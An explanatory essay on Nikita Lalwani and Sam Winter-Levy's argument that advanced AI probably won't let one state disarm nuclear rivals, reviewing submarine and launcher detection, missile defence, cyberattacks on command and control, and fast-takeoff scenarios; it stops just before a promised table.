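# Nikita Lalwani on whether advanced AI would give one state a decisive strategic advantage

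## What is the claim, and how did Lalwani come to examine it?

Nikita Lalwani is a lawyer and former White House official who writes about emerging technology and national security. With Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, she has examined a common claim in writing on AI strategy, that the first state to build superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) could disarm and dominate its nuclear rivals. They think this is unlikely because AI will probably not end nuclear deterrence, and while deterrence holds, even a very large lead in AI will not give a state unlimited power over nuclear-armed rivals. They allow for one large exception, a "fast takeoff", in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it within weeks or months. That "could really change the calculus", Lalwani said in an interview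 with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit.

Winter-Levy also said plainly in the interview that if they turned out to be wrong, a state that used AI to escape nuclear retaliation could threaten and coerce its adversaries as no state can now. So the two sides agree on a good deal, including that AI will bring great economic and military advantages, but they disagree about whether those advantages would extend to nuclear weapons.

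### How nuclear deterrence works

Deterrence means dissuading an adversary from doing something. The adversary holds back because it expects to lose too much in pursuing its aim, doubts it would succeed, or expects a penalty larger than any possible gain. Nuclear deterrence relies on the fear of nuclear retaliation, which must persist even if the adversary could strike first and target the weapons that would be used to retaliate. A state therefore needs a second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear strike of its own, which Lalwani calls the cornerstone of nuclear deterrence.

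A nuclear deterrent depends more on whether the weapons would survive an attack than on how many there are. A state with far fewer than a thousand warheads, aboard submarines that nobody can find, would have a stronger deterrent than a state with a thousand at a few known bases, where one well-aimed attack might destroy them all. When each of two rivals has a second-strike capability, attacking first is suicidal for either, a condition strategists call mutual assured destruction. Pimpale (2026) writes in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that mutual assured destruction has limited conflict between the great powers since the late 1950s, but thinks a large enough lead in AI could end that condition.

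States protect their nuclear weapons in different ways. Britain relies only on submarines, while the larger powers use several methods at once. The United States has a triad of land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. Its land-based intercontinental missiles sit in hardened silos, which an enemy can locate but must hit very accurately. Its missile submarines are extremely hard to find, and its bombers can leave their bases. Russia and China also rely on road-mobile launchers, large vehicles that carry and fire a nuclear missile and survive by moving and hiding. The United States has none because, according to Winter-Levy, officials judged that the public would not tolerate nuclear missiles being driven around their cities.

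This variety is meant to keep any single breakthrough from defeating the whole arsenal. Better tracking of trucks doesn't help an attacker find submarines, and an attacker who finds every submarine must still deal with the silos and bombers at the same moment. States also have different things to fear because their mixes differ. The United States keeps a much higher share of its warheads at sea than Russia or China does, so it would have the most to lose if the oceans became easy to search.

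Nuclear-armed states can still pressure one another, and even go to war, but such contests are decided differently. Winter-Levy takes this idea from Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis, two of the main theorists of nuclear strategy: once both sides have nuclear weapons, the "balance of power" (who has more weapons, money and resources) matters less than the "balance of nerves" (who has more resolve, who will run a higher risk of escalation, who cares more about the outcome). Without threatening deliberate suicide, the weaker side can take steps that make a nuclear war or accident somewhat more likely, and leave the stronger side to decide whether the issue is worth the danger.

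The stronger side may well keep pushing on a minor matter, but it probably won't when the rival's territory or the survival of the rival's government is at stake, because the rival then cares more and will accept more risk. This restricts what coercion can achieve, and it is why the United States has limited leverage over Russia despite an economy about fifteen times as large. A lead in AI could shift the balance of power enormously without removing that limit, unless it also took away the rival's second-strike capability.

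### The idea of a decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the opposing idea, "decisive strategic advantage", in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Takahashi (2023) quotes the definition in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* as a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable complete world domination". Bostrom mainly had in mind an AI system or the project that controlled it. Writers on strategy have since applied the term to states, to mean a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on every rival.

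Takahashi proposes a stricter test, under which a state has a decisive strategic advantage only if it can effectively counter every possible move by its opponents, including nuclear retaliation. A state that had located all but one of a rival's missile submarines would not meet this standard.

Definitions also differ on whether the state must be willing to use its advantage. For Bostrom, a state could have a decisive strategic advantage and choose not to use it. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, argues that the definition should include willingness, because a weapon its owner would never use can hardly count as decisive. The same essay lists the conditions for mutual assured destruction: leaders must be able and willing to retaliate, their weapons must survive an attack, and the retaliation must do harm the attacker cares about. A decisive advantage has to break at least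 one of these conditions, or the threat of retaliation will still deter the state that holds it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a leading statement of the claim in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that superintelligence would mean billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human ones, working day and night. If they worked on weapons, they could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of a year or two in AI would then become a lead of decades in military technology.

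Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much such a lead matters. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The US-led coalition had no great advantage in numbers, but its technology was some 20 to 30 years ahead, with guided munitions, better sensors and early stealth aircraft. The ground war took 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

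The next step is the one that concerns Lalwani. Aschenbrenner thinks it likely that superintelligence would allow a state to destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent before the rival could use it:

- Better sensors, and better analysis of what they pick up, would locate even the quietest submarines now in service, and mobile launchers too.
- Millions or billions of drones the size of a mouse would slip behind enemy lines, find the nuclear forces and sabotage them.
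- Missile defence would improve dramatically, and robot factories might turn out thousands of interceptors for each missile on the other side.

This leaves out inventions that nobody can yet describe. A lead of a couple of years would mean "complete dominance", and if AI improved fast enough, a few months might be enough.

The argument is better supported for conventional war than for nuclear war. The Gulf War is good evidence that a technological lead can decide a conventional war. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the war is not evidence about whether a similar lead would overcome a second strike. For that, Aschenbrenner relies mostly on machines that do not exist yet, plus one real case, the interception of nearly all of some 300 missiles that Iran fired at Israel. Those missiles carried conventional warheads, and a defence that lets through one in a hundred is far less adequate against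 nuclear ones. The argument also matches future sensors against current submarines, which is reasonable if the rival has no time to respond but much less so if it does. Aschenbrenner concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow things down, but holds that a decisive advantage requires nothing "godlike".

Much policy thinking depends on this assumption. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, who oppose a race to superintelligence, point out that the case for racing assumes the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. They quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calling on a coalition of democracies to use AI "to achieve robust military superiority". If AI spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading state might not gain that advantage.

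### Dominance and sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy*

The version of the claim that Lalwani and Winter-Levy name and respond to appeared in March 2025 in *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper distinguishes two levels of advantage that an AI-designed "superweapon" might bring. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in many ways, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecked a country's critical infrastructure, but their nuclear deterrents would still work. A "strategic monopoly" would upend the nuclear balance as well, and could give one state "complete dominance and control" over its rivals.

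Hendrycks and colleagues list routes to a monopoly that overlap heavily with Aschenbrenner's: a "transparent ocean" in which submarines cannot hide, AI that pinpoints mobile launchers, and a missile shield good enough to stop retaliation. They add AI-made deceptions that would confuse an opponent about what was happening, and they allow for weapons nobody has foreseen. They write mostly in the conditional, describing what a monopoly could do if a state got one, and give far less attention to how hard it would be to get.

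They also don't want anyone to try. They expect that rivals would sabotage a state that bid for AI dominance, with anything from covert cyberattacks that spoil a model's training to physical strikes on data centres, and that this threat would deter states from trying. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and recommend that states keep it stable by making clear in advance how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals inspect them.

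Lalwani and Winter-Levy disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues about whether the advantage from advanced AI would be as large and as attainable as the phrase "complete dominance and control" suggests, not about whether a state should seize world power.

That question is still open among scholars. In October 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cited Aschenbrenner and *Superintelligence Strategy* in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* for the worry that AI could neutralise a nuclear deterrent. For the opposing view, they cited the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such efforts and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. They suggest that people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. If they are right, that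 is a reason to doubt confident answers either way, including Lalwani's "probably not".

### Lalwani and the two texts

Lalwani spent several years working on policies meant to keep the United States ahead in technology before she wrote about how much a lead would be worth. In 2022 and 2023, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, she was senior adviser to the director of the CHIPS Program Office at the US Department of Commerce. She helped set up that office, which administers $39 billion in incentives for making semiconductors in the United States. In 2024 and 2025 she worked at the White House, as one of the National Security Council's directors for technology and national security. According to the Carnegie Endowment, her work there covered semiconductors, AI, export controls and other parts of the technology competition with China.

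She is now a nonresident scholar at Carnegie and an associate at the law firm Jenner & Block, where she advises clients on national security, human rights and emerging technology. Earlier she was a foreign correspondent for the *Wall Street Journal* in New Delhi and a staff editor at *Foreign Affairs*, which later published the article.

Lalwani's career has not involved nuclear forces, and on technical points she and Winter-Levy openly rely on specialists, among them Tom Stefanick on submarines, Thomas MacDonald on mobile launchers and Laura Grego on missile defence. They mostly add the link between that work and claims about AI. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that people who know AI are generally not experts on deterrence, while nuclear specialists do not necessarily follow the frontier of AI. Both guests wanted the two groups to talk to each other more.

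Goldstein and Salib (2025) had already asked in March, in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, whether AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, would break the system of deterrence that kept the superpowers from total war. Lalwani and Winter-Levy's article, "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?", followed in *Foreign Affairs* in August 2025. It is a short piece for general foreign policy readers, and it ends with advice to US officials.

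The interview covers the same material in more detail, and the host, Rodriguez, repeatedly questions the weak points. Rodriguez recorded it for 80,000 Hours on 24 November 2025, and the organisation released it on 10 March 2026 as *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence (probably)*. It is the fuller source on fast takeoff, which the article treats only briefly.

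Early in the interview, Lalwani divided the problem into two questions. The first is whether advances in AI will give any state the means to defeat a rival's second strike, whether by destroying the weapons, cutting the communications through which leaders order their use, or shooting down the missiles. The second is whether, and how, those means would translate into geopolitical dominance.

Advocates of the claim tend to treat these as the same thing. Aschenbrenner moves within a few lines from being able to destroy a rival's deterrent to having complete dominance, as though the two were equivalent. Winter-Levy complained to 80,000 Hours that the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" also "conflates a lot of different things".

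Separating the questions makes the claim harder to establish, because its defenders must now answer yes to both. A state might be able to find every enemy warhead and still not dare to attack, or attack successfully and still fail to get its way. Answering no to the question about disarmament would not quite settle the matter, because AI could still bring dominance through means other than nuclear weapons, such as economic pressure or control of information.

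## Could AI let one state disarm another's nuclear forces?

Lalwani described to 80,000 Hours three ways a state might try to avoid nuclear retaliation by a rival. It could destroy the rival's whole arsenal before the rival can use it, which strategists call a "splendid first strike". It could block the retaliation with missile defences. Or it could disable the rival's nuclear command and control, meaning the sensors, command posts and communications through which leaders detect an attack and order a response. She and Winter-Levy accept that AI could help with all three, but they doubt it would make any of them dependable enough to act on. They are least sure about cyberattacks on command and control.

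### Finding submarines

Submarines are probably the hardest part of a splendid first strike. Winter-Levy said that one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that failed to destroy even one probably could not call the result a victory.

AI would help an attacker find submarines mainly by combining weak evidence. A submarine makes a little noise, its steel hull slightly distorts the local magnetic field, and its wake may leave faint patterns on the surface that satellite radar can detect. Machine learning could combine these signals with intercepted communications and human intelligence, and detect patterns that analysts miss. Uncrewed underwater vehicles could patrol continuously. AI might also help an attacker hack the systems a navy uses to communicate with its submarines.

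The main obstacle to finding submarines is seawater, which blocks nearly all electromagnetic radiation, so radar is far less useful against them than against ships and aircraft. Low-frequency sound travels a long way, but the ocean distorts it. Submarines are also getting quieter while shipping makes the sea louder. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) reports that warming is shortening the range of acoustic detection in most of the areas it studied. Nuclear submarines are already so hard to hear that a British and a French one collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

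Better software can only partly make up for this, as Stefanick (2025) explains in *Undersea nuclear forces*, the paper Winter-Levy relies on. A detection program set to catch faint signals will also react to noise, and because submarines are rare and noise is everywhere, false alarms soon outnumber real contacts. If operators make the program less sensitive, it misses submarines. False alarms also produce false tracks, which look just like real ones. Above a certain density of false alarms, a tracking program can fail even with unlimited computing power. A superintelligence would face the same limit, because it couldn't recover information that the sensors never recorded.

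Stefanick works through an example that deliberately favours the searching side. Five Russian or Chinese missile submarines patrol 3 million square kilometres of sea, each in its own area of 600,000 square kilometres. Ten American attack submarines search for them, two to an area, and already know each area's boundaries. They travel at 10 kilometres an hour, detect anything within 10 kilometres, never have a false alarm and meet no resistance.

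If the targets stayed still, a complete sweep would take 63 days. Because they move, they can slip into water the hunters have already covered, and the chance of finding any given one never reaches 100%. The standard formula for that chance is 1 − e^(−t/T), where t is the search time and T is the time for a complete sweep. After 180 days, the hunters have a 95% chance of finding any given submarine, but only a 77% chance of having found all five (0.95 to the fifth power). After 60 days, the chance of having found all five is about 10%. American submarines patrol an area roughly ten times as large, so finding them would take about ten times as long.

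These figures depend heavily on the detection range. A sensor that worked at 100 kilometres instead of 10 would cut all the search times to a tenth. A new kind of sensor would therefore endanger submarines more than better analysis of existing data would. Stefanick finds no demonstrated technology that could detect submarines this way from space. He also does not think uncrewed vehicles could follow submarines across the open ocean. They lack endurance, so they would have to hand over the pursuit to one another. If they could signal over 10 kilometres, covering 10 million square kilometres would take about 100,000 of them.

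The hunted side can also make its submarines harder to find by jamming signals or using a decoy that plays a recording of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Russia and China keep their submarines in "bastions", defended seas near their own coasts, where mines and seabed sensors threaten any hunter that enters. AI may help the defender more in these waters, because the defender can collect data there all the time. Stefanick concludes that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond.

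Sanchez (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* after examining quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. Only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, improved detection, and the gains were "evolutionary rather than revolutionary".

Others are less confident. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) warned that new sensors and big-data analysis might expose both submarines and mobile missiles. Asia Times reported a forecast that the oceans could become transparent to sensors in the mid-2030s, and Chinese claims that an AI system could cut a submarine's chance of survival to 5%. Two analysts at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, replied that such a system would need layers of connected sensors and presumably a lot of data on the submarines' signatures.

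A former commander of the US Pacific Fleet recalled that the navy once knew "exactly where" Soviet missile submarines were. The episode shows that submarines are safe only while their ability to hide keeps up with efforts to find them. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such an acoustic advantage over Russia or China, but his forecast covers foreseeable technology, not what a superintelligence might invent.

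### Finding mobile launchers

The case that AI could help find nuclear forces is stronger on land. Winter-Levy called the search for road-mobile launchers "in many ways" a proven application of AI, because it involves recognising patterns in a very large body of data. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides plenty of pictures for training an algorithm to recognise them.

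The attacker wouldn't need to know exactly where each launcher was. In most unclassified models, it uses nuclear warheads to bombard the whole area where the launcher might be. Its supply of warheads is limited, so if AI shrinks that area by a factor of ten or a hundred, a previously impossible attack might become possible.

That is also why faster launchers are a useful countermeasure. Suppose a satellite spots a launcher in open country and a warhead arrives 30 minutes later. At 20 kilometres an hour, the launcher could by then be anywhere within 10 kilometres, an area of about 314 square kilometres. At 40 kilometres an hour, the area is four times as large, though the gain is smaller if the launcher is limited to a few roads.

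Lalwani listed other countermeasures, many of them simple. Crews can hide launchers under bridges or in tunnels, and move them in short bursts at night or under cloud. A state can cover roads with netting and build decoy vehicles, so the attacker has more to watch and less confidence in each sighting. In a crisis, the defender could also attack satellites to open gaps in coverage, though that would be highly provocative.

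She drew on work by Thomas MacDonald, who wrote in the abstract of a Stanford talk, *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023), that existing scholarship vastly underestimates how hard mobile launchers are to track because it implicitly assumes states will operate them badly. In an earlier study, *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) doubted that a proposed American space radar could track China's DF-31 missiles persistently, but also concluded that the missiles' survival was not guaranteed, given the size of the American arsenal.

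Satellites have improved greatly since then. Fetter and Sankaran (2024) report in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that the world launched about 100 satellites a year between 2000 and 2010, and more than 2,800 in 2023. One commercial network of 21 satellites can photograph a given place about six times a day, and its owner plans to raise that to as many as 30. Thirty evenly spaced passes would still leave gaps of 48 minutes, in which a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour could travel 32 kilometres. But a military power could shrink those gaps by combining several networks with radar satellites and drones.

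Most of these countermeasures protect launchers that have already left their bases. Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that launchers in garrison are easy targets. A state that keeps many of them there in peacetime relies on having enough warning to disperse them, which a surprise attack would aim to deny.

### The view that nuclear forces are already vulnerable

Lalwani and Winter-Levy assume that second-strike forces are secure today. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press disputed this in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017). They argued that more accurate weapons had made hardened silos less secure and that better sensors were making forces harder to hide. If they are right, AI would speed up a decline that is already under way.

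The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) similarly found that the United States and others were increasingly able to attack mobile nuclear forces. *The Erosion of Mutual Vulnerability* extends the argument to conventional weapons, which it says are now accurate enough to threaten hardened silos.

There is little disagreement that more accurate missiles have made silos vulnerable. In their *Foreign Affairs* article, Lalwani and Winter-Levy themselves describe silos as much more vulnerable than mobile missiles. The dispute is about whether better sensors will make submarines and mobile launchers vulnerable too.

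Charles Glaser, a political scientist, organised a project on that question, for which Stefanick wrote his paper. In *The end of MAD?*, which summarises the results, Glaser (2025) judged America's prospects for damage limitation "poor and declining". Damage limitation means destroying as many enemy weapons as possible to reduce the harm of retaliation, without expecting to eliminate it. A splendid first strike is much harder, so if Glaser is right, the prospects for one are even worse. Fetter and Sankaran are more even-handed, writing that a combination of new technologies could allow persistent tracking of mobile forces, but that the same technologies might also help states deceive their adversaries and communicate more robustly.

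### Disabling command and control

An attacker that couldn't find every weapon might try to stop the order to fire. Lalwani said American command and control consists of more than 150 separate systems, including infrared satellites that detect missile launches, ground radars, fixed and mobile command centres, and the links that carry orders to the forces.

Winter-Levy thinks AI might help an attacker track mobile command posts, aim more precisely at airborne ones, and target early-warning satellites. It would do little against the deepest bunkers, some of which lie about 700 metres underground, because they would probably survive a direct nuclear hit even if the attacker knew where they were.

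Cyber operations worry him more. AI-assisted hackers might get into a rival's networks, disable its early-warning systems or interrupt the transmission of orders, and the vulnerabilities they would need may already exist. Modernisation could add more vulnerabilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) says the move from analogue to digital systems brings both greater resilience and "unprecedented vulnerabilities". Winter-Levy noted that even a delay caused by a cyberattack might give the attacker time to hunt down submarines and launchers. An attacker could therefore combine cyberattacks with other methods, and several partial successes might together achieve more than any one alone.

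The main defence is redundancy. States run several networks on different frequencies and with different software, and some parts may not be digital. An attacker would probably need to stay inside those networks for a long time, and each extra day would add to the risk of discovery. A victim that discovered the intrusion might mistake it for the start of a nuclear attack. Defenders can also use AI to look for flaws in their own systems. Fetter and Sankaran add that large groups of small satellites could replace the few big ones that now provide early warning, so an attacker would have many more targets to destroy.

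Even a successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which may contain an order to retaliate. The commander opens it after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation automatically if an attack destroyed the national leadership. Such arrangements protect well against an attacker that cuts communications, but less obviously against one that keeps the channels open and sends false reassurance through them.

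There is also less evidence on this route than on submarines, because the weaknesses of nuclear networks are secret, while the physics of sound in water is public. Winter-Levy admits to "huge uncertainty" here, and he argues from general features of computer security rather than an assessment of any actual system.

### Sabotage by drones

Lalwani and Winter-Levy do not answer Aschenbrenner's argument, in *Situational Awareness*, about sabotage by mouse-sized drones in either the article or the interview. Some of what they say about other methods applies here. Drones waiting near a base for months could give the plan away, as malware in a network could, and the attacker could not rehearse the whole operation. Drones that small would also be little use against a submarine in mid-ocean. But they would be a serious threat to launchers in garrison, bombers on runways and command posts above ground.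 A drone already beside a launcher would also remove the delay between spotting the target and hitting it, which faster launchers exploit.

Ukraine attacked Russian airfields with weapons it had smuggled deep into the country. Winter-Levy uses this case to suggest that a state could smuggle nuclear devices past a perfect missile defence. The attack supports Aschenbrenner's view at least as well, since it shows that an attacker can get weapons to military bases far inside a nuclear power. But it does not show that anyone could reach every base at once without being noticed.

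### Stopping the missiles

Missile defence has about 30 minutes to work, the flight time of most land-based missiles between the United States and Russia or China. In that time it must detect the launch, track possibly hundreds of missiles moving at 20 times the speed of sound, predict their paths and hit them. Lalwani thinks American defences would probably work against a single missile but would succeed far less often against a large attack.

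AI could predict trajectories better, speed up decisions and help design lighter, more agile interceptors. It could also help defences distinguish real warheads from decoys, which imitate their radar and heat signatures. Decoys work well in space because light objects travel just as heavy ones do when there is no air to slow them. If a missile releases one warhead and nine convincing decoys, a defence that can't tell them apart needs at least ten interceptors.

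A program that sorts warheads from decoys needs reliable data on both, and the attacker controls much of that data. The attacker can hide its decoys until a war, or stage misleading missile tests for the other side's sensors to record. It can also fire from unexpected directions, use manoeuvrable hypersonic missiles or attack the defences themselves. Winter-Levy referred listeners to a paper by Laura Grego on how this competition between offence and defence is likely to develop, and said most experts think it strongly favours the attacker. Decoys are usually cheaper than interceptors, although Pimpale argues that cost, rather than physical impossibility, has protected deterrence so far.

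To show the scale of the problem, Winter-Levy said the United States was talking about spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. He gave no source for the figure, which is best read as a rough projection. He also did not name the system, but he probably meant Golden Dome, the multilayered defence that President Trump ordered in January 2025. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century*, Congress identified close to $24 billion for Golden Dome in the 2026 financial year, less than 1% of the $3.5 trillion.

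Even a perfect missile defense would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear weapon. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a supposed range of thousands of miles, and a state could hide small nuclear devices in enemy territory in advance.

### Certainty and testing

Rodriguez asked what would follow if AI could find every weapon. Lalwani replied that a state could be completely certain it had found them all only if it was also completely certain it had seen through every countermeasure. Suppose a rival has 50 launchers and the attacker's system detects 50. The attacker would see the same display whether the system had found all 50 launchers or had found 45 launchers and five decoys while missing five launchers hidden in a tunnel.

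AI may also improve deception. Lalwani cited Edward Geist, a RAND Corporation researcher, who has written that states could offset an adversary's improved surveillance by using AI to optimise deception. Stefanick expects a more modest effect at sea, where simple decoys already work well. Geist also argues that some of the attacker's problems may be computationally intractable even for extremely advanced AI, but Winter-Levy was not sure he would go that far.

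An illustrative calculation, not taken from Lalwani or the specialists she cites, shows how hard a perfect strike is. Suppose an attacker must destroy 100 targets and has the same, independent chance of destroying each. Its chance of destroying them all is that chance raised to the power of 100.

| Chance of destroying each target | Average number that survive | Chance of destroying all 100 |
|---|---|---|
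| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 99% |

An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each target will therefore probably miss at least one. Even at 99.9%, it has about a one in ten chance of facing retaliation, which could involve many warheads if the surviving target is a submarine.

Real failures would not be independent, because one undetected type of decoy or one software error could save many weapons at once. For the same average success rate, this improves the odds of a perfect strike. In the extreme case, where the targets all survive or all perish together, a 99% success rate gives a 99% chance of destroying everything and a 1% chance of full-scale retaliation from an untouched arsenal. With independent failures, the chance that six or more of the 100 targets survive is less than one in a thousand. An attacker that assumed independence would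 therefore underestimate its chance of complete success and, by a much larger factor, its chance of facing large-scale retaliation.

A shared flaw is also the hardest kind of error to find beforehand. An attacker can test a missile or a sensor separately, but, as Winter-Levy pointed out, it can't rehearse an attack on every enemy submarine, or try its malware on the real command network without appearing to start a war. It would have to use simulations, which are only as good as its knowledge of some of the best-protected systems in the world.

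Tracking is easier to test than the strike itself. A navy that believes it is following every enemy submarine can predict when each will return to port, then check by satellite. Years of correct predictions would reasonably give its leaders more confidence, but the navy would have tested its tracking only in peacetime, when the rival has good reason to hide its best decoys and jammers.

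## Could AI advance faster than rivals can protect their weapons?

Most of the countermeasures that Lalwani and Winter-Levy rely on take time. A state has to notice that its weapons have become easier to find, decide how to respond, and then build decoys or retrain its crews. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the critical question is whether AI progress turns into a military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. If it does, it opens a window of vulnerability, in which a threatened state's nuclear forces are exposed until its defences catch up with the rival's new capability.

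A window of vulnerability can open even if AI improves gradually, because a government may react slowly for bureaucratic or political reasons. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a state makes a breakthrough in tracking mobile launchers and takes 12 months to put it into service. Its rival learns of the breakthrough after nine months and needs another 24 to respond. The rival would then be vulnerable for 21 months, from month 12 to month 33. If it learned of the breakthrough immediately, the window would shrink to 12 months. If it still learned after nine months but could respond in three, because it needed only netting and decoys, there would be no window.

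A window for launchers alone would still not allow a splendid first strike, unless the attacker also knew where the rival's submarines were.

### What a rival would notice

How soon a rival reacts depends partly on what it can see. Winter-Levy pointed out that if the United States used AI to process intelligence it already collects, the change could be "relatively invisible" to its adversaries, since the satellites would stay the same and only the software would change. Rivals would see physical changes if it filled the ocean with sensors or built a huge missile defence, so they would probably have more time to respond.

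In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) raise a similar worry about scientific research. Big advances used to require many people and a lot of money, which made them partly visible to other states. If AI could make important discoveries inside a data centre, outsiders might see very little.

AI progress that rivals cannot see is probably more dangerous to mobile missile launchers than to submarines. Finding submarines would probably take new sensors, in numbers that a rival might notice. But the United States may already have much of the data it needs to find mobile launchers, so a secret improvement in software might expose Russian or Chinese launchers while their submarines stayed hidden.

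An attacker could also disguise what it was building. Pimpale suggests that a state might pass off nuclear weapons in orbit as a network of space data centres. The plan would fail if the rival found out, and a single spy could reveal it. An open build-up doesn't depend on secrecy and might persuade the rival to give in without a war, but it gives the rival time to prepare. Pimpale concedes that it is generally much easier to preserve the ability to retaliate than to defend against retaliation.

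### The hunt for Soviet submarines

Winter-Levy's example of a window comes from *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green 2015), a history of American efforts to find Soviet nuclear forces. Early Soviet missile submarines carried short-range missiles, so they had to enter the Atlantic to threaten the United States. That meant passing between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, where the US Navy could concentrate its search.

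The navy listened with SOSUS, a network of underwater microphones. At a certain depth, differences in temperature and pressure bend sound back towards the same layer of water, so it can travel hundreds of miles with little loss. SOSUS gave American aircraft and attack submarines a rough area to search, though it couldn't pinpoint a submarine. An American submarine could then follow a Soviet one, sometimes for its entire patrol. The practice was common enough that American submarines collided with the ones they were following at least three times in 1970. The late 1960s and early 1970s became known as the "happy time" of the American submarine force.

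In the 1970s the Soviet Union introduced Delta-class submarines, whose longer-range missiles could reach the United States from defended waters near home. Those waters were too shallow for sound to travel long distances in the same way. The US Navy responded by trying to pick up the Deltas as they left port, towing long lines of microphones behind ships, and developing sensors it could lay quickly near Soviet bases. It also reportedly tapped undersea cables that carried Soviet naval communications.

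Winter-Levy reads this as a case in which the Soviet Union adapted slowly but the United States still never became able to carry out a splendid first strike. The Soviet Union had time to recover, but it was vulnerable for years, and many outside experts did not know this. The physicist Richard Garwin thought it "inconceivable" that a navy could secretly follow an entire submarine fleet for long.

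Long and Green conclude that second-strike forces have been far more vulnerable than most analysts believed, a less comforting lesson than the one Winter-Levy draws. They take no position on whether an American attack would have succeeded, and some of their evidence is indirect because the relevant intelligence is still secret. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praised their research but expected critics to object to how often Long and Green use words such as "likely" and "could have".

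Their account of mobile missiles shows that an attacker can be slow too. In 1985 the Soviet Union deployed the road-mobile SS-25, and the Reagan administration ordered an urgent programme to target such missiles. The programme aimed to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75% of them, far short of a splendid first strike. It included a stealth drone to follow the launchers, but the Cold War ended before the drone entered service. By 1988 the US Air Force had studies on how to retarget its missiles more quickly, but it fielded the improvements only in the 1990s.

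### What would still slow a fast takeoff

A fast takeoff could shorten the research needed for a new weapon from years to weeks. Lalwani accepts that this could change the strategic assessment, and thinks governments should take the possibility seriously even if they consider it unlikely. In their *Foreign Affairs* article, Winter-Levy and Lalwani link such a takeoff to the full automation of AI research, which might suddenly increase capabilities and threaten deterrence in ways nobody can yet predict.

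They still expect some limits. AI cannot evade the laws of physics, and a state can't rehearse a strike on its rival's whole arsenal. Armed forces also have to work new systems into their doctrine, organisation and training, which usually takes much longer than the technical breakthrough. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, made a similar point to Pruet and colleagues, comparing a military that can't absorb AI to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut. Winter-Levy said it was impossible to know how long the delay would last, and that it would vary greatly between states and leaders.

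The physical limits are the most reassuring because they apply however fast AI improves. Bureaucracy is less reassuring because it also slows the defender. If AI produced a breakthrough in a week and both governments then took two years to act on it, the rival would gain no protection, because its defenses would be delayed as long as the attack. The attacker has the harder job, since its whole plan must work the first time. But a government that expected to lose its lead within months might skip some of the testing and attack despite the lower chance of success.

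### If AI made missile defence cheap

Pimpale makes the strongest objection to the idea that rivals will keep up, and it does not depend on a fast takeoff. Pimpale's scenario is set in the mid-2030s, after AI has kept improving at about its recent pace. One country is well ahead, and AI systems can do most of the intellectual work of designing and producing military hardware, though they are not necessarily superintelligent.

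Pimpale starts with the cost of a disarming strike, which would require networks of surveillance satellites, underwater drones and a great many interceptors. If AI cut the leader's costs but not its rival's, the leader could afford all of these at once. The rival could build more missiles, but the leader could counter them for less than they cost to build.

The key measure is the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side spends on a weapon with what the other must spend to neutralise it. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million. If the rival spends $100 million on 100 more missiles, the leader must spend $1 billion to stop them, so it loses the competition even if every interceptor works. If AI reduced the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the leader could stop the same 100 missiles for $10 million, a tenth of what the rival spent.

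The result depends on how far the price falls and how many interceptors each missile requires. The table extends Pimpale's example to a missile with nine convincing decoys, which takes ten interceptors to stop.

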